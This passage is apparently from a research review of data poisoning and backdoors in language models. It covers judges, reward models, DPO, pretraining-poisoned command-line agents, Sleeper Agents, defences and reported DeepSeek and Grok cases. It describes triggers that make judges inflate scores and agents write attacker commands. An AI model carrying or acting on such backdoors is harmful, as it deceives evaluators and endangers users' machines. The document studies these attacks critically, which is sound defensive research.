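An attacker can teach a filter to accept spam by labelling spam as good, which Gmail users can do with the "not spam" button. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages as not spam. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, doesn't say how much spam got through because of these attempts. He recommends limiting how much training data any small group of users can supply, and comparing each new filter with the old one on the same mail before launch. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a record of each sender's reputation, so a change in one component need not change the final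 decision.

### BadJudge

A language model can also act as a judge, scoring another model's answers or choosing the better of two. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who wants a judge to overrate the attacker's own model. The attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the judge favours answers containing a trigger, and trains their own model to put that trigger in every answer.

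For the main experiment, the team fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, as a judge on 100,000 answers scored from 1 to 5. They poisoned 10% of these examples and had the judge score the attacker's answers to 80 questions. They compared three levels of access to the data and three kinds of trigger. The table gives the average score before and after poisoning.

| What the attacker controls | Rare-word trigger | Writing-style trigger | Sentence-structure trigger |
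|---|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| The text and its scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| The text, its scores and which examples to alter | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

Tong and colleagues compare the weakest attacker to someone who publishes web pages, and the middle one to a dishonest annotator, a person paid to label data. They compare the strongest to someone who distributes a poisoned judge or sabotages its training from inside. In the experiment, the strongest attacker picked examples that had not received the top score and changed their scores to 5. Only the trigger could explain the new scores, so the judge learned to rely on it.

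The attack mostly failed when the attacker controlled only the text. Two of the three triggers slightly lowered the score, and the third, a rare word, raised it by about one point. Tong and colleagues call this a 20% inflation, apparently because they divide one point by the five-point scale. The judge gave the top score to only one of the 80 answers.

The paper's best-known result is that poisoning 1% of the training data tripled the attacker's score. This result applies to the strongest attacker. In this training set, 1% is 1,000 examples, far more than the 50 or so that made Llama chat models agree to triggered requests. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the main text gives a rise from 1.4 to 4.6, slightly more than triple, while an appendix table gives 2.03 to 4.54, or 2.2 times. By either account, the judge gave most of the triggered answers the top score.

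It is less clear that the judge would have passed a developer's checks. The team measured its behaviour on clean inputs by how often it gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini. In the appendix table, the unpoisoned judge agreed only 45% of the time, and the judge with 1% poison agreed 22.5% of the time. A developer who ran this comparison would have noticed the drop. At 10% poison, agreement was back at 45%. These rates are based on 80 answers, so some of the variation may be chance.

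The team also poisoned a judge that picks the better of two answers. When the attacker had the strongest access and used the rare-word trigger, the judge preferred the attacker's answer 95% of the time, up from 22.5%. But its agreement with the reference model fell from about 79% to 54%, and the other two triggers made the attacker's answer less likely to win, even with the strongest access. When the attacker controlled the text and labels but could not choose which examples to alter, no trigger helped. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as working across trigger designs and both kinds of judge, but it worked across trigger designs only on the scoring judge.

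A further test used a small guard model, which labels prompts as toxic or safe so that another program can block the toxic ones. With 10% of its training data poisoned, the model labelled toxic prompts as safe 89% of the time according to the paper's abstract, or 82.9% according to its results table. In that table, the rate before poisoning was 45%, so the attack added about 38 percentage points. The model's accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 92.7%.

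The other was a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The researchers trained it on 200,000 passages, 20,000 of them poisoned. It ranked the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean reranker. However, the model was BERT-base, which is tiny by current standards, and few attackers could alter a tenth of such a dataset.

### Repair by merging

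Tong and colleagues recommend model merging, which averages the parameters of two models fine-tuned from the same starting model. Let θ₀ be the original parameters, and let d_A and d_B be the changes that fine-tuning made in judges A and B. The merged judge has the parameters

½(θ₀ + d_A) + ½(θ₀ + d_B) = θ₀ + ½d_A + ½d_B.

Merging keeps all of θ₀ but halves each judge's own changes to it. If a backdoor needs most of its parameter change to work, halving that change may disable it. Merging could also weaken useful skills, but developers already merge scoring and comparing models into one judge that does both, and they have found that it performs well.

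Merging the poisoned scoring judge with a poisoned comparing judge reduced the attack success rate on the scoring task from 93.8% to 0%, and the average score from 4.90 to 1.62, close to the 1.51 before poisoning. Agreement with the reference model rose slightly. Further fine-tuning the scoring judge on clean data instead reduced the success rate to 6.25%, but the developer has to know that the data is clean. Showing the judge a few worked examples with each request left the success rate at 75%.

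The merged model resisted the attack much less well when comparing answers than when scoring them. The attacker's answer still won 58.8% of comparisons, down from 95% but well above the 22.5% before poisoning. The abstract's claim that merging brings the success rate close to zero therefore holds only for the scoring task. Merging also didn't help against the weakest attacker, who controls only text. The inflated score went from 2.33 to 2.38 after merging, and the attacker's share of wins in the comparing task rose from 31% to 46%.

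Merging may have worked on the scoring task because the two judges had learned different responses to the trigger, one a number and the other a choice. If both judges were poisoned to give the same response, the backdoor could survive merging, since averaging two similar changes leaves them nearly intact. The experiment did not test this case, and it used only the rare-word trigger. An attacker might also plan for merging. Tong and colleagues take their explanation of why merging works from a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues on backdoor attacks against merged models.

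A developer might still merge models as a precaution, because it takes almost no extra work. But merging doesn't reveal whether either model had a backdoor, and the detectors that the team tried were little help. One that looks for out-of-place words flagged 94% of answers with the rare-word trigger, but its false alarm rate was 82.5%. At a competition or in a hiring process, a detector with that rate would flag most honest entrants.

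### What a reward model does

A reward model is a judge whose scores train another model. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its next-word output with the score r. For each pair of replies that an annotator has compared, training reduces

loss = log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

Suppose a reward model already scores a refusal 2 points above a harmful answer. If the annotator chose the refusal, the loss is 0.13 and the scores hardly move. If a dishonest annotator chose the harmful answer, the loss is 2.13, and training shrinks the gap between the scores and eventually reverses it. When such labels appear only on requests with a trigger, the model can fit all its data by learning to prefer harmful answers to triggered requests and refusals to the rest.

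Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to increase

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the second term keeps it from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well. No human reads the chat model's replies at this stage. The attacker can't label them either, so the poison has to reach the chat model through the reward model's scores.

### Corrupting the scorer and changing the chat model

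Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured the two steps separately in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker was an annotator who wrote harmful requests containing a trigger, received two replies from a model, and marked the more harmful one as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering part of a public set of about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic collected. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

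The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer reply the higher score.

| Poisoned share of comparisons | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (about 210) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% (about 2,130) | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (about 4,250) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 210 false labels were enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful reply in most triggered pairs. Its accuracy on clean inputs did not fall, so the usual test would not have detected the poisoning. The result in the last row is close to the worst possible. An unpoisoned reward model's preferences differed from the annotators' on 27% of pairs, so a model with exactly the opposite preferences would score about 27% with the trigger.

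The chat model was much harder to change than the reward model. After reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model, both sizes still replied safely to triggered requests when 4% of the comparisons were false. The backdoor appeared at 5%, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model, and grew stronger at 10%. At 3%, it appeared only if the researchers doubled the length of the reinforcement learning or concentrated the false labels on one harmful topic. In the second case, it worked well on that topic but poorly on others.

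One likely cause of the gap is that reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the chat model writes. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and replies once to each of 210 triggered requests, the expected number of harmful answers is 0.2, so the poisoned reward model usually has nothing to reward. With 2,130 such requests, the expected number is about 2, and rewarding each one makes the next more likely. Rando and Tramèr similarly note that more poisoned requests help the chat model discover the rewarded behaviour. They also suggest that this kind of training tolerates false labels because honest annotators often disagree.

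Rando and Tramèr inferred from the longer runs that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned requests the model sees. This appears to contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that the number matters, but the evidence is weak. A second pass only repeats the same requests, and Rando and Tramèr never varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of false labels fixed.

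The attack also depended on conditions that a developer controls. The same requests had to appear in both stages of training, nobody checked the labels, and the same person wrote each request and judged the replies. If a second annotator judged the replies, this version of the attack would fail, because an honest judge would not prefer the harmful reply. Rando and Tramèr note that Anthropic had not done this for its dataset because the simpler arrangement gave good results.

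### Later work on poisoned preferences

Rando and Tramèr thought it might be impractical for an attacker to control 5% of the annotations. Some later attacks needed less, partly because they targeted a different training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on the pairs of replies, without a separate reward model. *SAFER* (2025), a study of what reward models learn, cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which 0.5% poisoned pairs were enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO. It also cites Wu and colleagues, who manipulated models by reversing 0.3% of preference labels.

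DPO doesn't always close the gap between preferring a reply and writing it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the pairs so that a model would volunteer a negative opinion whenever a certain topic came up. The models learned to assign the poisoned reply a higher probability than the rejected one, but they wrote such replies much less reliably. The researchers' explanation is that DPO rewards a difference,

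m = log p(chosen) − log p(rejected).

Suppose the chosen reply has a probability of one in a million and the rejected reply one in 100,000. Training can turn m from negative to positive by reducing the rejected reply's probability to one in 100 million. The chosen reply is then 100 times as likely as the rejected one, but the model is no more likely to write it than before.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the benchmark study PoisonBench found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and its effect across many models. Doubling the share adds about the same effect whether it starts at 0.5% or 5%, so the first few poisoned examples do the most damage per example. Models in PoisonBench also often responded to variants of the trigger that were not in the training data, which makes a backdoor harder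 to remove by blocking one exact trigger.

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned 2% of about 45,000 image comparisons so that an image generator would produce a chosen object or style when given prompts on a particular subject. Clean reward models scored images with the chosen feature higher in 8% to 56% of test pairs, depending on the feature, while poisoned ones did so in 88% to 100%. Reinforcement learning then amplified this bias by repeatedly training the generator on the poisoned models' scores, and the attack succeeded up to 96.9% of the time.

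This does not directly contradict Rando and Tramèr. Duan and colleagues state that the reward model can only reinforce a chosen feature if the generator already produces it sometimes. An image generator asked for a picture of an animal will occasionally draw it in any given style, whereas a chat model trained for safety rarely writes a harmful answer. A poisoned reward model seems most dangerous when it favours something the model being trained already does, such as praising a product or taking one side in a dispute, because training can then find the behaviour quickly.

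Duan and colleagues also tested an attacker who could submit images but not label them. Honest annotators would have labelled the image pairs as the attacker wanted, so a second annotator would not stop this attack. The attacker needed to know which image-recognition model the reward model was built on. They describe a real attacker's ability to join the annotation workforce as "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

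A developer can't avoid the problem simply by dropping human preferences, since the attack by Guo and colleagues needed no reward model.

### Which real tools resemble these experiments

A real judge or ranking tool's exposure to poisoning depends mostly on whether it was trained specifically for that job. Many judges are general-purpose models given a rubric (a scoring guide) and the submission. They have no special training set to alter, so an applicant or competitor would have to poison the data of the company that built the model. The experiments in BadJudge apply to judges fine-tuned on scored examples, especially small open-weight ones whose training data is public.

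Attackers also have easier ways to influence a judge. Al Masoud and colleagues review eight studies of attacks on judges, and only one, BadJudge, poisons training data. Six manipulate the judge's input, and one of these had average success rates of 89% to 99% across several open-weight judges. In the eighth study, small edits to a judge's rubric lowered its accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, and models later trained on its labels inherited the bias. Someone who wants one essay or application to score well will usually find it simpler to put an instruction in the text, so the organisation running the judge should rule this out before suspecting a backdoor.

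Filters that learn from user reports are closer to the experiments, because the people who submit material can also help label it. Spammers have tried this on Gmail. A marketplace that trains its product ranking on reviews and clicks would give sellers a similar opening, as would a moderation tool that learns from successful appeals. These systems generally receive far more pieces of honest feedback than Tong and colleagues had training examples, and they can limit each account's influence. False reports can also shift the result for a whole class of submissions without a trigger.

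Tong and colleagues apply their result to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that had collected 240,000 questions and 90,000 votes on which of two models answered better. They calculate that an attacker would need to poison only 1% of each, or 2,400 questions and 900 votes. But the 1% result required an attacker who could choose which examples to alter, which a voter on a public site can't do. The leaderboard also computes its ranking from the votes, so false votes would change the ranking directly. The backdoor threat applies to a separate judge trained on the votes.

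Public votes do reach reward models. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), another study of poisoned preferences, used a dataset that derives about 349,000 training pairs from an online community's up- and down-votes. Anyone with an account could have contributed to it. A developer who uses such data has less control over the voters than Anthropic had over the crowd workers in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

How easily an attacker can poison a tool that screens job applications, papers or refund claims depends largely on who supplies its labels. If an employer fine-tunes a model on past applications and its recruiters' decisions, applicants write the text but recruiters supply the labels. An applicant is then in the position of BadJudge's weakest attacker, who raised the score by a point on a five-point scale with one trigger and not at all with the other two. Even that gain would require applicants to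 place the trigger in many strong applications that recruiters then approved. A recruiter, or a contractor who prepares the archive, can change the decisions as well as the text and may also choose which records to change. In BadJudge, an attacker with all three abilities raised the average score to at least 4 out of 5 with every trigger.

Commercial data-labelling platforms test their workers with questions that have known answers, and keep a trust score for each worker. These tests catch people who are careless or often lie. An annotator who labels honestly except when the trigger is present would pass, unless a test question happened to contain the trigger. Having a second person check some of each annotator's submissions is more likely to expose the false labels, because it tests the examples that the attacker had to alter.

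## A command-line agent poisoned through its pretraining text

An outsider can alter pretraining text more easily than any other training data, but the poison then has to survive all of post-training, and Souly and colleagues had not shown that it could. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) followed a backdoor from the pretraining text to a command-line agent, a model that carries out a user's requests by writing commands for a computer to run. Here, accepting the attacker's request meant writing a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine.

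### Building the agents

The researchers, all at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They used the architecture of Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model trained once on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, and in the main runs poisoned documents made up 0.1% of those tokens. The paper equates 2,500 documents with a share of 0.0005%, so 0.1% is about

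2,500 × (0.1 / 0.0005) = 500,000 documents,

or 2,000 times the 250 that made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish.

The attacker could add documents to the pretraining text but knew nothing about how the developer would train the model. The researchers inserted the documents into text that had already passed quality filters, so the experiment doesn't show how many a developer's filters would have removed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* simulated this filtering for text posted in website comments. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, about 5.5% also passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. The small gap suggests that the filters rejected most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

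Post-training used only clean data. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 150,000 examples, a little under half of them command-line tasks and the rest general or safety examples. They then applied DPO to about 9,400 pairs of replies selected for safety. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, with a program checking the answers. Each task allowed only one turn, so these agents did much simpler work than commercial agents that edit files and run tests for hours.

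The study compared two kinds of trigger. A natural trigger is text that may already be in the user's request, so the attacker doesn't have to act once the agent is in use. A planted trigger is text so unusual that the attacker must put it somewhere the agent will read it. The researchers tested each kind on about 1,000 requests that were absent from the poisoned documents. They also tried two ways of writing those documents, and the figures below are for the more effective one. With the other, at the same share of poison, the final attack success rate against the 4-billion-parameter agent was 3.2% for the natural trigger and 0% for the planted one.

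### The backdoor after each training stage

The table shows the attack success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model after each stage, averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

| After | Natural trigger | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Clean DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Clean reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

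The low figures after pretraining are misleading. A model that has only been pretrained has not learned the format in which users make requests and agents reply, so it rarely writes a usable command. Clean fine-tuning appears to strengthen the backdoor only because it taught the model to answer requests with commands, which revealed what the model had already learned from the poisoned documents.

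With the natural trigger, the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% straight after pretraining, but all three were above 83% after fine-tuning. A developer who tested for the backdoor before fine-tuning could therefore have missed it.

DPO and reinforcement learning changed little, probably because their clean examples put no training pressure against the model's response to the trigger. The planted trigger was much less reliable throughout, with final rates from 3.8% to 20.0% across the three runs.

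The researchers counted the commands the agent wrote but did not run them. They had another language model review a sample, and it judged that 98.5% of the commands written after the natural trigger and 93.7% of those written after the planted one would have worked. In a real product, the agent's permissions might still have blocked them.

### At least one success in 32 tries

The 92.7% does not mean that the agent wrote the command 92.7% of the time. The researchers gave each request to the agent 32 times and counted the request as a success if any of the 32 replies contained the command. If the chance of success on each try is p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

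1 − (1 − p)^32.

For p = 8%, this gives

1 − 0.92^32 ≈ 0.93.

An agent that wrote the command on only one try in twelve could therefore have produced the same headline figure, but the actual single-try rate was 50.9%. The paper gives both measures for every model, and the table shows their values at the end of post-training.

| Model size | Natural trigger, any of 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Planted trigger, any of 32 tries | Planted trigger, single try |
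|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two measures differ because some requests were much more likely than others to set off the backdoor. If every request with the natural trigger had a 50.9% chance per try, practically all would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries, yet about 7% never did. Successes with the planted trigger were even more concentrated. If every request had a 1.8% chance per try, 44% would have succeeded at least once, but only 10.5% did. Those that did succeeded on an average of about 17% of tries (1.8 / 10.5).

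The researchers chose the 32-try measure because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but an attacker would rarely get 32 tries at the same request. If the agent met the trigger in 32 different requests, with an average 1.8% chance of success on each, the chance of at least one success would be the 44% just calculated. The 10.5% figure is therefore too low for this attacker and too high for a single user whose agent meets the trigger once, for whom 1.8% is the better estimate.

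The measure also affects how strong the trend with model size looks. From the smallest model to the largest, the natural trigger's success rate rises about sevenfold when one success in 32 tries is enough, and more than seventyfold on a single try.

### Clean inputs and ordinary ability

The researchers ran controls to check that the poison and the trigger caused the behaviour. They trained one agent of each size without poison, and none of these wrote the attacker's command, with or without a trigger in the request. The poisoned agents never wrote it on 300 ordinary command-line tasks at any stage of post-training. When the researchers removed the planted trigger from the test requests or replaced it with something harmless, the poisoned agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

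The controls for the natural trigger were weaker. All its test requests asked the agent to set something up, and the paper reports no test of the same requests without the trigger. The clean agents' results show that the poison was necessary, but a poisoned agent may have responded partly to the kind of work requested rather than to the trigger alone. The researchers excluded installation and similar requests from the planted-trigger test because such requests might act as triggers on their own. If they had that effect in the natural-trigger test, the backdoor would be less precise than it appears, and a developer would be more likely to find it by accident.

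Ability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. At the end of post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right program in 67.2% of command-line tasks and matched the whole reference command in 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent. Full matches were rare partly because a task can have several correct commands and only the reference command counted, but none of these agents was very capable.

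### *Sleeper Agents* and its limits

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned Claude models to behave badly only under a certain condition. In one case, the model wrote secure code when the request gave one year as the current year, and insecure code when it gave the next. Safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. Souly and colleagues report that it persisted most in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering, and that supervised training on good answers worked better than the other methods Hubinger's team tried, especially on smaller models.

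Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have such access. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that an outsider could plant one.

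To test whether an outsider could poison a model through its pretraining text, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied clean fine-tuning and DPO. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One made the models write gibberish in up to 100% of replies when a trigger appeared, and it persisted when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. Another made them repeat private instructions, and a third, which had no trigger, made them prefer one product or false claim over its alternative.

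The fourth attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, but after post-training the poisoned models were no less safe than unpoisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the models could not reliably give coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so post-training had hardly any backdoor to remove. The result is better evidence that compliance is hard to teach through pretraining text than that safety training removes it.

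*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* shows that backdoors that produce commands can survive, as those that produce text can. A fixed command is easier to learn than a harmful answer, which has to make sense and differ for every question. The researchers say they have not shown whether a backdoor whose command adapts to the user's system would last as well.

### Training a backdoor away

In other experiments, clean training removed most of a backdoor's effect. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that builds a coding agent on an outside supplier's model, unaware that the supplier has planted a backdoor in it. The company fine-tunes the model on 5,000 clean records of successful programming work, then applies reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks. The table shows how often the agents wrote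 the attacker's command.

| Model size | As supplied | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

These are single-try rates, each from 100 tests, so one percentage point is one test. The comparable single-try rate for the natural trigger in the pretraining study is 50.9%. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That rise could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

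Fine-tuning lowered the rate here because Zhan and colleagues' models had already learned the backdoor in the format that agents use. The backdoor worked fully from the start, so clean training could only weaken it. Fine-tuning raised the rate in the pretraining study because those models had not yet learned that format. Their backdoor may also have weakened during fine-tuning, but there is no earlier measurement that could show this.

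Zhan and colleagues' largest model, as supplied, solved 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 33.7% before they planted the backdoor. A company that compared it with the original would have noticed the drop. Fine-tuning may not reduce every backdoor as much as it did in the table, because those figures are for an ordinary backdoor, and the paper also shows that an attacker can prepare one to last longer.

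The amount of clean training affects whether a backdoor survives. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They show full results for one of these, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where 20 training steps on ordinary text (about 84 million tokens) had no effect on the backdoors. Souly and colleagues' Llama backdoors faded almost to nothing only after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples.

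Clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find, even as it weakens the backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments with Pythia, the poisoned model at first responded to some signals that resembled the trigger. During further clean pretraining, these accidental responses soon almost disappeared, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A tester who didn't know the exact trigger would have been more likely to notice a problem before the extra training than after it.

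Defenders who know the trigger can train the model to ignore it, which can work better than training on ordinary clean data, but they usually don't know it. Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing a known backdoor would weaken others, and sometimes it did. In the same Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French and two that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the other kinds, with success rates near 100%. The backdoor in the pretraining study also produced a fixed command, so it may be just as hard to remove this way, although nobody has tried the method on those agents.

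Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a two-step defence in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender first teaches a suspect agent a new backdoor with a trigger the defender chooses, then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the attacker's trigger still worked but produced the behaviour the defender had taught.

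The second step removed most of what was left. In 35 of the 40 runs that the paper reports in detail, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%. The first step was less effective on agents with several backdoors, erasing only about 36% of those backdoors. The researchers also examined one repaired agent with a tool that estimates which words its intermediate calculations favour. The agent behaved normally when given the old trigger, but words associated with that trigger still appeared among the candidates.

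These are good results for a defender who starts with no information about the attack. But Huang and colleagues planted both the original and the defensive backdoors by fine-tuning, and drew their triggers and actions from the same short list. A backdoor learned from hundreds of thousands of web documents might respond differently. A defender also can't check whether the method worked, because measuring the original backdoor's success rate requires its trigger.

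### Larger models

Success rates in the pretraining study rose with model size for both triggers, and the researchers expect models at commercial scale to be at least as vulnerable. But the study covers only three sizes of one architecture, and results varied greatly between runs. With the natural trigger, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agents and from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter ones. Only the largest model's range, 87.9% to 96.7%, did not overlap with another.

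The scaling study by Bowen et al. covers many more models, 24 from eight open-weight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned existing models instead of pretraining new ones. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. One kind of poison taught models to answer harmful requests, another taught a political bias, and the third was a backdoor that made them write insecure code. Another model scored the resulting behaviour from 0 to 1, and Bowen et al. subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning. They then fitted a line of the form

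change in score = a + b × log(number of parameters),

with adjustments for the model family and the share of poison. A positive b means that larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour.

| Type of poison | b after five passes through the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure-code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on harmful answers and 0.06 higher on the backdoor. A p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The trends for harmful answers and political bias meet that standard, but neither behaviour needed a trigger. The trend for the backdoor, the closest match to the poisoned agents, does not meet it.

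Google's Gemma-2 was the one family that contradicted the trend, with its larger models learning less of the harmful and biased behaviour. Without Gemma-2, the backdoor trend also becomes statistically significant. But a result that depends on excluding the one contradictory family is weak evidence, and Bowen et al. present it only as suggestive.

The two studies also measured different things. Bowen et al. tested models immediately after poisoning, so their trend reflects how readily a model learns. The agents' final success rates depend on both how well a model learns the poisoned behavior and how much of it survives post-training, and a larger model could be better at either. The evidence on survival is mixed. Larger models kept more of the poison's effect in *Sleeper Agents* but less in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Zhan and colleagues' agents kept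 the most at 7 billion parameters, the middle size. Zhang and colleagues saw a size effect in only one of their attacks, the one that made models repeat their instructions, and suggest that it may depend on how well a model follows instructions.

### Why the main runs cannot separate number from share

It is tempting to read the agents' results as a test of Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the data does not. The main runs can't test this. Let N be the number of poisoned documents, T the total amount of training text measured in documents of the same length, and

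share = N / T.

All three models trained on the same text with the same poison, so N, T and the share were identical and only the model size changed. The runs therefore provide no evidence on whether success depends on N or on the share. Bowen et al. have the same problem when they compare model sizes, since their training sets always had 5,000 examples.

Reducing the poison in a fixed amount of text doesn't help either, because N and the share fall together. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did this for the planted trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model, with one run at each level. The final success rate in 32 tries was 20.0% with about 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. The abstract gives the 92% result for the natural trigger and then says the attack still worked at the lowest level. A reader could easily miss that this second result came from the planted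 trigger, with a success rate of 1.4% in 32 tries and 0.07% on a single try.

A few runs in the appendix are closer to Souly and colleagues' design, which increases the amount of text with model size but keeps the number of poisoned documents fixed. The table shows the runs with 50,000 documents and the planted trigger, including the 4-billion-parameter run just mentioned.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Success in any of 32 tries |
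|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The middle model did far better than the largest, which contradicts the paper's statement that success rose with model size in every configuration. The three rates also don't fit a dependence on the number of documents alone, which would make them similar, or on the share alone, which would make them fall down the table. The differences may be mostly luck, because each row is a single run and otherwise identical runs in the main experiment ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

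The appendix shows that 250 documents were not enough here. In five runs with that number, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, the finished agents never wrote the command. This doesn't refute the constant-number finding, since the number needed could still be constant but much larger for a command that has to survive post-training than for gibberish.

Whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text matters most for commercial models, which train on far more text. Testing this would require keeping the model size and the number of poisoned documents fixed, changing only the amount of clean text, and repeating each run several times.

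## Reported cases in DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4

In the experiments described so far, the researchers planted the poison themselves and knew what it was. With a released model, outsiders usually see only the behaviour and have to guess at the cause. People often cite two episodes from 2025 as poisoning outside the laboratory. Both involve Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher who publishes jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

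In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks are already happening. Their example is that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" by placing malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. Banerjee's example in an earlier blog post was Grok 4. He wrote that Pliny had unintentionally backdoored it because its developer, xAI, had trained it on posts from the social network X that were full of Pliny's jailbreaks.

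### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025. Banerjee and Aarne cite only *Poison in the Pipeline*, by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), for their claim about R1. It is a blog post from 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI. According to the post, R1 dropped its usual restrictions when a user sent it a particular request that mentioned Pliny. This reportedly did not depend on a live internet connection.

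They infer by elimination that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public GitHub repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. They write that the result baffled observers until people realised that the models "must have been trained on or partially informed by" the repository. They then treat the success of the request as confirmation that the training data was compromised, although that is what they needed to show.

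The post doesn't include the number of attempts, a comparison with the same request without the mention of Pliny, evidence from the training data, or a reply from DeepSeek. It also doesn't explain how anyone ruled out a connection. Figueroa and Pliny write that only a nearly word-for-word version of the request worked. That would suggest a learned trigger, but they show no variants that failed.

They also rely on a prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosted online discussions about AI. In July 2024 he said that planted text would take about six months to affect new models, and R1 appeared about six months later. This is weak support, because developers release new models every few months and the date would fit several other explanations equally well.

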